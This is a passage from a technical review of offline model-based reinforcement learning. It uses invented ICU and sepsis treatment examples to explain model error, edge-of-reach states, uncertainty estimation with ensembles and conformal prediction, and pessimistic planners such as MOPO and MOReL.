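This gives 3.2 out of 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 49.7 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. No better bound is possible under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. Suppose a stable patient scores 1 every hour and always stays stable, but the model includes a 1% chance per hour of a permanent collapse, after which every hour scores 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the patient's state is worth 100 in reality and about 50 in the model. If instead the real patient has the 1% risk and the model omits it, the error is just as large but far more dangerous.

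#### Why the typical error can be smaller

A model reaches the bound only if it is wrong in the same direction at every step and confuses the best possible state with the worst. Most errors have a smaller effect, and errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model predicts a blood pressure of 71 mmHg instead of 70, the two states are worth nearly the same, so $G$ is close to zero however often this happens. If the states a model confuses never differ in value by more than 1 point and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the exact formula limits the error to 0.19 out of 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$, and to 0.99 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

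However, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is optimistic for a treatment that doctors rarely gave. If the treatment succeeds 75% of the time and the model predicts certain success, the distance is 0.25. If the model is this wrong everywhere, Lobel and Parr's bound is 16.5 out of 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Nobody can calculate $\varepsilon$ from the records either, because that would require knowing the true probabilities.

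A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* replaces the worst-case error with the model's average error on the data, but adds a term that grows as the new policy departs from the policy that produced the data. A low average error is therefore a reason to trust the model for a policy close to what clinicians did, but a weaker reason the further the policy moves from that.

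The lemma compares the value of one policy in the model and in the real environment, but a hospital would also want to know how far the policy chosen with the model falls short of the best one. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall is at most twice the bound on the value error. The model can underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one, each by up to the bound, and it ranks the worse policy higher only if the two errors together exceed the real difference. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chosen policy could be up to 6.4 points out of 20 below the best.

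### How one-step errors grow

The simulation lemma measures errors in value. Compounding error is easier to see in the states themselves. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a simple version for a system without randomness. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the largest error in a single prediction, measured in the units of the state, and let $L$ be the most by which one real step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action. If the error after $k$ steps is $e_k$, the next step multiplies it by at most $L$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$. Starting from $e_0 = 0$,

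$$e_k \le \varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} L^{i}$$

If each hourly prediction of blood pressure adds an error of 1 mmHg, the bound on the total error after 24 hours is about 88 mmHg for $L = 1.1$, 24 mmHg for $L = 1$, and 5 mmHg for $L = 0.8$. With $L = 0.8$, the bound never exceeds 5 mmHg, however long the rollout, because the system shrinks old errors as fast as the model adds new ones.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction errors compound in simulated systems whose stability they could set. In clearly stable systems, a neural network's error soon levelled off. Near the point of instability, accuracy fell quickly as the rollout got longer, and in unstable systems the predictions diverged so fast that computing the error became impractical. The system's own dynamics had a stronger effect than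 anything else they varied, including the amount of data and the design of the network. By analogy, a model may predict a patient's condition a day ahead fairly well while the body still regulates blood pressure, but less well as the patient goes into shock, when a long forecast could matter most.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the error in each period's reward into two parts. Response error comes from predicting the wrong result for people whose condition is simulated correctly. State-displacement error comes from earlier drift in the rollout, which has put people in the wrong conditions. A model may predict the effect of a vasopressor at a pressure of 50 mmHg exactly and still evaluate a treatment plan incorrectly, because by hour ten its simulated patient is at 65 and the real one is at 50.

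### Ten treatments and one apparent cure

So far the policy has been fixed, but an optimiser compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest $\hat{J}(\pi)$. The exact formula shows that $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is the real value plus a multiple of the average of $G$. A policy can therefore score well because it is good for patients or because the model overestimates its value, and the optimiser cannot distinguish between the two.

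Suppose ten treatments each have a true success rate of 75%, and doctors tried each one on four patients. The probability that a given treatment worked for all four is $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$, and the probability that at least one of the ten did is $1 - (1 - 0.75^4)^{10} \approx 0.98$. If any did, a planner that uses the raw frequencies will pick one of them and estimate its success rate at 100%, although on average one in four patients who receive it will not recover.

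Each of the ten estimates is unbiased, since over many repetitions a treatment's recorded success rate would average 75%. The bias comes from choosing the highest of the ten, which would average 99%. Ten times as much data, or 40 patients per treatment, would lower that average to about 85%, which is still ten points too high.

In this example, all the treatments are equally good, so the planner's choice does no harm. That changes if there is also a standard treatment that truly succeeds 80% of the time and has 9,960 records. Its estimated success rate will be very close to 80%, but with probability 0.98 the planner will still move every patient to one of the rare treatments, with a predicted failure rate of zero. Five more patients in every hundred will then fail to recover than under the standard treatment. Even if the ten rare treatments each succeeded only half the time, there would still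 be a 48% chance that at least one had a perfect record and was chosen.

#### Why a good test score does not prevent it

Modellers usually check a dynamics model on records held out of the training data, and in this example the model would pass easily. Its estimates for rare treatments are off by 16 percentage points on average, but only 0.4% of the records involve those treatments, so the average error over all patients is about 0.4 points. The test weights each treatment's error by how often doctors gave the treatment, whereas the simulation lemma weights it by how often the new policy gives it. Once the optimiser has chosen a rare treatment for everyone, rare treatments account for all of the policy's decisions, even though they appear in only 0.4% of the records.

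A model can have a low test error and still lead to poor decisions. Testing the rare treatments separately would be more informative, but the test set would contain only a few patients for each. Such a test would also count pessimistic errors, which do less damage. If a treatment failed in all four patients by bad luck, the planner would avoid it, and future patients might miss a benefit but would not suffer an unexpected harm.

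The more an agent plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the flaws, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A policy for ICU-Sepsis chooses among up to 25 treatments in each of several hundred states, so it has far more chances than a planner with ten options to pick a treatment whose record looks good by luck.

### Value estimates that rest on guesses

It might seem safer to dispense with the model and learn values directly from the records. But model-free methods have a closely related weakness. Their targets, as in fitted Q-iteration, include the current estimate for the next state (*bootstrapping*):

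$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, but the next action, $\pi(s')$, comes from the new policy. If no doctor ever gave that treatment in that condition, its estimated value, $Q(s', \pi(s'))$, is a guess. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*. It occurs when the data don't include that state and action together, or when the few recorded outcomes misrepresent the true probabilities. Even with adequate data, a network can be inaccurate for the actions the new policy prefers, because training gives most weight to the actions most common in the data.

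A small error in the estimated value of an untried action can grow very large through repeated updates. Imagine a patient who stays in the same state and receives a reward of 1 every hour, so that at $\gamma = 0.99$ the true value is 100. Let $Q$ be the network's estimate for the recorded treatment, and suppose its estimate for an untried drug is always 1 point higher. The policy chooses the drug, so the target for the recorded treatment becomes $1 + 0.99\,(Q+1)$, and repeated updates settle at 199. If the estimate for the drug is instead always 2% higher, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 1.02\,Q = 1 + 1.0098\,Q$. Because the multiplier exceeds 1, the estimate grows without limit. Starting from 100, it passes ten billion after about 1,800 updates.

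Fujimoto and colleagues observed this kind of instability in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, on three datasets without letting it act. The first contained a million varied steps from another DDPG agent's training. The second came from a DDPG agent that was still learning, and both agents trained on the same data at the same time. The third contained a million steps from an expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.

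When trained on the expert data, the offline agent failed by quickly switching to actions that the expert never took, because nothing in the data lowered their estimated values. Hospital records have the same gap wherever doctors are competent. If they all know that a drug is dangerous in kidney failure, none of them gives it to those patients, so the records contain no deaths that would show a learner the danger.

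Values can be overestimated even when the guesses are not too high on average, because the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate and so selects guesses that err upwards. Bootstrapping then passes these errors back to earlier states. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern in Atari video games with data from a single policy. The existing algorithms it tested did worse than that policy, and the best-performing algorithms also had stable value estimates.

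Model-free learning is also subject to these errors. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table, Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values for an MDP whose transition probabilities are the raw frequencies in the data. An action with no records keeps its initial value. In the ten-treatment example, a model-free learner would therefore choose the same false cure. *Offline Learning for Planning* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2020) concludes that the best policy for this estimated MDP more often than not performs poorly in the real one.

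### A perfect model that still fails

Wrong dynamics are only part of the problem. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested correct dynamics in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found that they did not solve it.

They studied a procedure that many offline methods share. It first trains a dynamics model on the records, then uses it to simulate short rollouts from recorded states, typically one to five steps long, and trains a policy and a value function on a mixture of real and simulated transitions. The rollouts are short because model errors compound. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains that a longer rollout accumulates more model error, while a shorter one makes the training target depend more on the value estimate at the end of the rollout. With five steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, that estimate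 has a weight of 0.95.

Most such methods also subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. Sims and colleagues took one of the strongest, MOBILE, and replaced its learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties fell to zero. The test used three simulated robots from D4RL, with three datasets for each. These are the average scores, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

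| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

When MOBILE used the true dynamics instead of a learned model, its score fell by at least 84% on five of the nine datasets, including all three for Walker2d, though two of the HalfCheetah scores hardly changed. Every uncertainty penalty vanishes under true dynamics, so the result applies equally to other methods that add such a penalty to the same procedure. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as a remedy.

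#### States at the edge of reach

Cutting the rollouts short causes this. If each rollout lasts $k$ steps, some states may be reachable from the recorded states in exactly $k$ steps but not in fewer, whatever the policy. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. Such a state can appear in the simulated data only as the last next state $s'$, never as a state $s$ from which the policy acts. Training therefore uses its value in the targets for earlier states but never updates that value.

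Suppose rollouts last five hours, and a patient develops a certain condition only after five hours of an unusually high vasopressor dose. The model may correctly predict how the patient reaches that condition, but the rollout ends there, so the learner never simulates what happens next and can assign the condition any value. If that value is too high by $\epsilon$, an estimate $m$ steps earlier is too high by $\gamma^{m}\epsilon$. The policy then steers patients towards the condition, so more of the rollouts include it.

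Sims and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a small environment where an agent moves around a plane. They trained the agent on the true dynamics, but with rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. It improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began heading for places it had no data about, and after about 160 rounds reached the edge-of-reach states. Its value estimates grew without limit, and its final policy ignored the reward. When the researchers inserted the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task. Because they changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that wrong values at those states caused the failure.

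Correct values could not be inserted for the D4RL robots, so the experiments there tested whether model exploitation could explain the overestimation. In the learned model, without penalties, the value estimates rose above $10^{10}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, accurate values of that size would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The average reward per step in the model was 4.89 for HalfCheetah, 2.37 for Hopper and 3.96 for Walker2d, compared with 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96 under the true dynamics. Since the model's average rewards were no higher than the true ones, the excess must have come from bootstrapping.

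#### The remedy and its implications

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, trains an *ensemble* of value functions, meaning several networks that start from different random weights. It uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

$$Q^{n}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\ldots,N} Q^{i}(s', \pi(s'))$$

The networks agree where training has updated them and tend to disagree at edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum lowers the value mainly at those states. Ten networks were enough on all but one dataset, which needed 30. An extra training term keeps the networks from becoming too similar. With a learned model, RAVL roughly matched the best earlier methods, and unlike MOBILE, it kept its performance when the true dynamics replaced that model.

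Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties had worked largely by accident. A model is usually least certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so a penalty meant to guard against model error also steers the policy away from those states. The correlation between one common penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was positive but modest, from 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out that penalties also help with real model errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) adds some independent support. When the penalties were removed, short rollouts led to severe overestimation, and longer rollouts reduced it.

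The experiment shows that model error doesn't explain every failure, but not that model error is unimportant. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates there. A model of a treatment with only four recorded patients cannot be assumed to be as accurate. The edge-of-reach problem also doesn't affect every planner. ICU-Sepsis is small enough that a planner can solve the Bellman equation for all its states at once, without truncated rollouts, so the edge-of-reach problem cannot explain its implausible 96% survival rate.

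Faulty bootstrapping is easier to detect before treating a patient than an error in the dynamics. One can run the finished policy in the model from start to finish and compare the total reward with the learned value. A learned value far above that total points to faulty bootstrapping. If the two agree, the values are consistent with the model, but the treatment may still be the false cure from the earlier example, because the error in the dynamics makes it look just as good in a full rollout.

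## Measuring what a dynamics model does not know

In the ten-treatment example, the false cure had four records and the standard treatment had 9,960, but the planner compared only their success rates. It would choose better if the model also gave the uncertainty of each estimate. This uncertainty must reflect a shortage of data to be useful, because the outcome of a well-understood treatment can also be uncertain.

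### Two treatments with the same forecast

Suppose one drug has helped 200 of the 400 patients who took it, and nobody has tried a second drug. With a uniform prior over each drug's success rate, the model predicts a 50% chance of success for both. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the next patient's outcome is 0.25 for both drugs.

The uncertainty about the documented drug is almost all *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data would not reduce it. Much of the uncertainty about the untried drug is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of data. If $\theta$ is a drug's unknown success probability and $Y$ is the outcome, the law of total variance separates the two:

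$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The split is $0.0006 + 0.2494$ for the documented drug and $0.0833 + 0.1667$ for the untried one. The difference matters when a policy gives the drug to many people. The chance that the drug fails in all of the next ten patients is about 0.1% for the documented drug and 9% for the untried one, because the untried drug may be one that fails in most patients.

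Valdettaro and Faisal apply the same split to a whole sequence of decisions. They draw many possible MDPs from the Dirichlet posterior and calculate the mean and variance of a policy's total reward in each. The variance of those means is the epistemic part, and the average of those variances is the aleatoric part. They tested this on a small grid where random pushes could move the agent off course. As expected, more data reduced the epistemic part, and more frequent pushes increased the aleatoric part.

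### Measures from posteriors and ensembles

For a model built from counts, the natural measure of epistemic uncertainty is the standard deviation of the Dirichlet posterior. It is 0.025 for the documented drug and 0.289 for the untried one. Quadrupling the number of records roughly halves the standard deviation.

Neural networks have no counts, so researchers usually train an ensemble of $N$ networks, often giving each its own random resample of the records. For a given state and action, network $i$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means. For a single variable such as blood pressure, the common measures are:

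- **Spread of the means:** $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2}$
- **Largest pairwise disagreement:** $\max_{i,j} |\mu_i - \mu_j|$, the measure in Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*
- **Largest predicted standard deviation:** $\max_i \sigma_i$, which Yu and colleagues use in MOPO
- **Ensemble standard deviation:** $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2\right) - \bar{\mu}^2}$

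In an invented example, three networks predict blood pressure an hour after a patient takes one of two drugs. For the well-documented drug, which has variable effects, they predict means of 69, 70 and 71 mmHg, each with a standard deviation of 12. For the untried drug, they predict means of 58, 70 and 82 mmHg, each with a standard deviation of 5.

| Measure (mmHg) | Uncertainty it captures | Documented drug | Untried drug |
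|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the means | Epistemic | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Largest pairwise disagreement | Epistemic | 2 | 24 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | Aleatoric, in principle | 12 | 5 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | Both | 12.0 | 11.0 |

MOPO's measure is higher for the drug that doctors know well than for the untried drug, and the networks' standard deviation of 5 for the untried drug is only a guess. The measure makes more sense on the deterministic D4RL robots, where a network learns a large $\sigma$ only if its own predictions are inaccurate, so $\sigma$ is a rough guide to model error.

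### Distance from the data and conformal prediction

Another approach ignores the model's predictions and measures how far a state and action are from the nearest record:

$$d(s,a) = \min_{(s_i,a_i)\in\mathcal{D}} \left\|(s,a) - (s_i,a_i)\right\|$$

A similar method fits a probability density to the recorded states and actions and treats low density as a warning. Both methods measure coverage, so they respond to a cause of epistemic uncertainty and not to randomness in the outcome. They also depend on the units. Unless someone rescales the variables, a 2 mmol/L rise in lactate, which can be serious, counts the same as a trivial 2 mmHg fall in blood pressure.

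*Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into an interval with a guaranteed success rate. Take $n$ records that the model did not train on and calculate the error $|s'_i - \mu(s_i,a_i)|$ for each. Let $q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest. For a new record,

$$\Pr\left(|s' - \mu(s,a)| \le q\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 99 records and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 14 mmHg, the next measurement falls within 14 mmHg of the prediction at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor.

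The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the new and held-out records is equally likely. This is plausible when each patient contributes one record and the same doctors treat the new patient, but not once a new policy chooses the treatments. Reweighting the records can correct for the change if the doctors' treatment probabilities are known, but not for a drug they never gave, because there are no records of that drug to reweight.

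Even under exchangeability, the 90% coverage is an average over all patients. If rare treatments account for 0.4% of the records, the intervals could miss the outcome of every patient who received one and still meet the 90% target. The intervals also don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If a drug has an estimated 50% chance of success, a 90% prediction set has to include both success and failure, whether the estimate is based on 400 patients or on none.

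### What a safety guarantee requires

A measure $u(s,a)$ supports a guarantee if it is never smaller than the model's true error anywhere the policy goes in the model. With total variation distance as the error, the condition is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\left(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\right) \le u(s,a)$$

Yu and colleagues call a measure *admissible* if this kind of bound holds for every state and action. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact formula behind the simulation lemma then gives

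$$J(\pi) \ge \hat{J}(\pi) - \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat{d}^{\pi}}\left[u(s,a)\right]$$

The right-hand side can be calculated from the model, so a planner can use it as a penalty and choose the policy with the best guaranteed value.

A measure can correlate perfectly with the true error and still break the condition, for example if it always equals a tenth of the error. Setting $u = 1$ everywhere satisfies the condition, since the distance cannot exceed 1, but the resulting bound is too low to be useful.

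Nobody can check the condition for an untried drug. In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical records, any prediction is off by at least 0.5 in one of them, so a measure admissible for both must be at least 0.5. A smaller value relies on an assumption about the drug that held-out records can't test.

Kidambi and colleagues build this limitation into their definition of "known", which covers a state-action pair only if the model's accuracy there can be guaranteed. A pair the model predicts accurately may therefore still count as unknown. In practice, MOPO and MOReL replace the true error with the ensemble measures above. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) does the same. The formal guarantees therefore don't automatically carry over to the algorithms people run.

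### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Let $m$ be the true mean outcome. The networks' average squared error has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - m)^2 = (\bar{\mu} - m)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

Disagreement measures only the last term. The error that all the networks share, $\bar{\mu} - m$, has no effect on it.

Suppose the records contain vasopressor doses of up to four units, and each unit raises blood pressure by 3 mmHg from a starting point of 60 mmHg. Three networks may continue the trend and predict 89, 90 and 91 mmHg at ten units. If the vessels stop responding once pressure reaches 75 mmHg, the predictions are too high by an average of 15 mmHg, but their standard deviation is only 0.8 mmHg. More records of low doses would bring the predictions closer together without making them more accurate at ten units.

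Networks can also share an error in regions the data cover. If every network is too simple for the true dynamics, they will all settle on similar wrong answers as the dataset grows. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends epistemic uncertainty as an indicator of model error only on the assumption that the model has enough capacity. An unrecorded cause of both treatment and outcome would also mislead all the networks in the same way.

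Sometimes training removes the disagreement between ensemble members. Valdettaro and Faisal tested an earlier method by Festor and colleagues, designed for medical decisions, in which an ensemble predicts the distribution of total reward. Its epistemic uncertainty ended up low no matter how uninformative the dataset was. The method did not represent uncertainty about the dynamics, so Valdettaro and Faisal argue that nothing kept the networks' uncertainty high where data were missing.

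### Tests against the true error

In simulators, researchers can compare these measures with the error itself. An early comparison by Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used two of the D4RL robots. In one test, they trained a model on one dataset and measured its errors on data that other policies had collected. In the other, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty and picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They then repeated each simulated step in the true simulator to find the model's error. These are the rank correlations between each measure and the squared error, where 1 means that the measure puts the errors in exactly the right order:

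| Measure | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise disagreement | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The choice among these three measures makes little difference, and Zhang and colleagues also found that policies performed similarly with the measures from MOPO and MOReL. The drop on HalfCheetah is more worrying, because policies that exploit the model are the most important to detect. Two other measures, which compare the networks' full probability distributions, had correlations near zero in that test.

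Lu and colleagues also noticed that large errors often came as isolated spikes during a rollout, so they tested whether the uncertainty measures could flag them. When the worst 1% of steps were counted as bad, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for a bad step than for an ordinary one 93% of the time. But because bad steps are so rare, its average precision was only 0.25, which means that roughly three in four flagged steps were false alarms, averaged over alarm thresholds.

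The measures were worse at recognising steps far from the data than steps with large errors. The ensemble standard deviation ranked one of the farthest 10% of steps above a nearer step 79% of the time, compared with 90% for ranking the steps with the largest errors above the others. Lu and colleagues think this weakness may help a policy, because a model can be accurate far from its data. That is reasonable to hope for with robots, which obey much the same physics in new positions. With an untried drug, nobody can tell whether the networks' predictions agree because they are correct or because they share an error.

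#### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if outcomes occur as often as it predicts, so that 90% of them fall within its 90% ranges. One test finds where each held-out outcome falls within its predicted distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. These positions should be spread evenly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and a uniform one, so 0 is perfect.

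Benechehab and colleagues used this statistic to compare their autoregressive model with an ordinary single network and an ensemble. On Hopper data from a half-trained policy, it was 0.056 for the autoregressive model, 0.117 for the single network and 0.233 for the ensemble. The ensemble overestimated its uncertainty, as true outcomes clustered near the middle of its predictions. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each network's standard deviation was already about right, so adding the disagreement between networks made the total too large.

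Policies trained with the three models scored 67, 33 and 14, in the same order as the models' calibration. This is only weak evidence for using calibration to choose a model, because the scores come from one robot and three training runs per model. The autoregressive model's advantage in calibration also faded over longer forecasts. On data from random actions, its calibration statistic rose from 0.134 after one step to 0.377 after ten, compared with 0.190 for the ensemble after ten steps. All these checks use held-out data from the old policy, so a model that does well on them may still be poorly calibrated for the new policy.

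### Uncertainty during a long rollout

The usual way to simulate with an ensemble is to pick one network at random for each step and draw the next state from its prediction. This makes disagreement between the networks look like randomness in the world. Frauenknecht and colleagues show this on a simple random walk, where the simulated outcomes spread much more widely than the real ones. Their method, Infoprop, estimates the uncertainty due to model error separately from the randomness of the world. It then adds up the information lost to model error along the rollout, so it can detect many small errors as well as a single large one.

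A small unicycle robot trained with Infoprop raced better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real-world practice. This is good evidence that uncertainty can guide the use of a model, but the robot kept collecting data, so its next run could reveal that the ensemble was overconfident.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where ensemble disagreement is a poor guide to uncertainty. The researchers studied a *latent* dynamics model, which compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. They trained it on four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task, and added an ensemble of five networks whose disagreement served as the uncertainty measure. For each run, they chose the 10 starting states with the lowest disagreement and the 10 with the highest, and used the model to simulate 50 steps from each.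 They then carried out the same actions in the true simulator to measure the error in the robot's predicted body position.

The prediction error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement between the networks stayed low from the familiar states. From the unfamiliar ones, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, even as the predictions got worse. The model also consistently overestimated rewards in rollouts from random starting states. Berger and colleagues explain that the simulated rollout drifts back towards situations common in the training data, where the networks agree, while the real robot is in a different state. They support this explanation with plots of the internal states, but describe the plots as qualitative evidence.

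These models learned from images and could collect data as they trained, so the result may not apply directly to hospital records. But the recurrent model that Sun and Tang built for sepsis also compresses a patient's history into an internal state. If it behaved the same way, a simulated patient given an extreme dose could soon resemble an ordinary survivor, and the networks' predictions would agree from then on. Adding up uncertainty along the rollout would still count the high disagreement in the first few steps. It would not help with rollouts from familiar states, where Berger and colleagues found that errors grew without any rise in disagreement.

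## Planning when the model is uncertain

An uncertainty estimate makes decisions safer only if the planner has a rule for using it. Most offline methods are pessimistic. They choose a policy using an estimate of its value that is deliberately low where data are sparse. The main alternative is to plan for average performance across all the models that fit the records, using a policy that adapts to how the patient responds.

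### The case for pessimism

The argument has four premises:

1. The model is least reliable for treatments with few records.
2. An optimiser tends to choose treatments that the model overrates.
3. Overrating a treatment does more harm than underrating it.
4. Doctors can fall back on an acceptable treatment with plenty of records.

Estimates from few records vary a lot by chance, and the planner in the ten-treatment example chose a treatment whose estimate was too high. That planner used raw frequencies. If it had used a prior that matched the real spread of success rates, its posterior means would have allowed for lucky runs, and on average it would not have overrated its choice. But nobody knows the right prior for a hospital. With a uniform prior, a treatment with four recoveries out of four gets an estimate of 0.833, so the planner would still choose it over a standard treatment that succeeds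 80% of the time. If the planner subtracts one posterior standard deviation, the estimate falls to 0.692 and patients stay on the standard treatment.

The premise about harm is more debatable. Failing to adopt a drug that would save five more patients in a hundred leads to as many deaths as adopting one that kills five more. But patients who miss the better drug still get the care they would have had anyway, and a later trial can reveal the benefit. This reasoning is much weaker for a disease that kills most patients under every documented treatment, because there is no decent fallback.

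If the premises hold, pessimism has a useful mathematical property. Let $L(\pi)$ be an estimate that never exceeds the true value $J(\pi)$, and let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy with the highest $L$. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge L(\hat{\pi}) \ge L(\pi) = J(\pi) - \left[J(\pi) - L(\pi)\right]$$

So $\hat{\pi}$ falls short of $\pi$ by at most the amount by which $L$ underestimates the value of $\pi$. For the planner to do nearly as well as a good policy, $L$ has to be tight only for that policy and can be far too low for all the others. But if a planner uses the model's estimates without accounting for their uncertainty, a large overestimate for a single bad policy can be enough to make it choose that policy.

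### Subtracting a penalty

MOPO, the 2020 method by Yu and colleagues, builds such a low estimate by changing the reward at every simulated step:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the measure of uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy inside the model with the new reward. Let $U(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of $u$ along a rollout of $\pi$ in the model. The policy's penalised value is $\hat{J}(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi)$.

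Suppose that $u$ is admissible, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. By the simulation lemma, $\lambda U(\pi)$ is then at least as large as the gap between $\hat{J}(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$. If $\hat{\pi}$ has the highest penalised value, then for every policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - \lambda U(\hat{\pi}) \ge \hat{J}(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda U(\pi)$$

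The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate the return of $\pi$ by up to $\lambda U(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda U(\pi)$.

The guarantee is most useful for policies that stay where the model is accurate. At $\gamma = 0.95$, $\lambda$ is 19. If $u$ averages 0.002 under the clinicians' own policy, then $U$ is 0.04, and the learned policy is at most 1.5 points out of 20 worse than the clinicians. For a policy with an average $u$ of 0.25, the same calculation allows a shortfall of 190 points, which is uninformative on a 20-point scale.

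The theoretical $\lambda$ also makes the penalty very large. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 99, so misplacing 1% of the probability at one step subtracts 0.99 points, nearly the maximum reward for that step. Yu and colleagues let the user choose $\lambda$ instead, because their practical measure of $u$ may not be admissible.

In one MOPO experiment, the data came from a simulated robot learning to run, and the researchers changed the reward to favour jumping. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for the same method without a penalty. So a policy trained with a penalty can still go beyond the behaviour in the data. But on Hopper data from a mixture of good and mediocre policies, MOPO scored only 24, while the unpenalised method scored 56 and a plain copy of the recorded behaviour scored 112. Such a large shortfall suggests that the theoretical guarantee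 did not carry over to the practical algorithm. Later comparisons, including one by Ni and colleagues, list 82 for MOPO on this task, so the result must depend heavily on tuning, implementation or the version of the data.

### Stopping at the edge of the known

MOReL, also published in 2020, by Kidambi and colleagues, divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown instead of applying a penalty that grows with uncertainty. Known pairs keep the model's predictions and the ordinary reward. An unknown pair sends the simulated patient to an artificial state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every later step. In the theory, $\kappa$ equals the largest possible reward, $R$, so reaching HALT is as bad as the worst possible future.

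Let $\alpha$ be the largest model error among the known combinations, and let $T$ be the time at which the best policy, running in reality, first takes an unknown action. Leaving aside errors in the planner and in the distribution of starting states, Kidambi and colleagues show that

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{4\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

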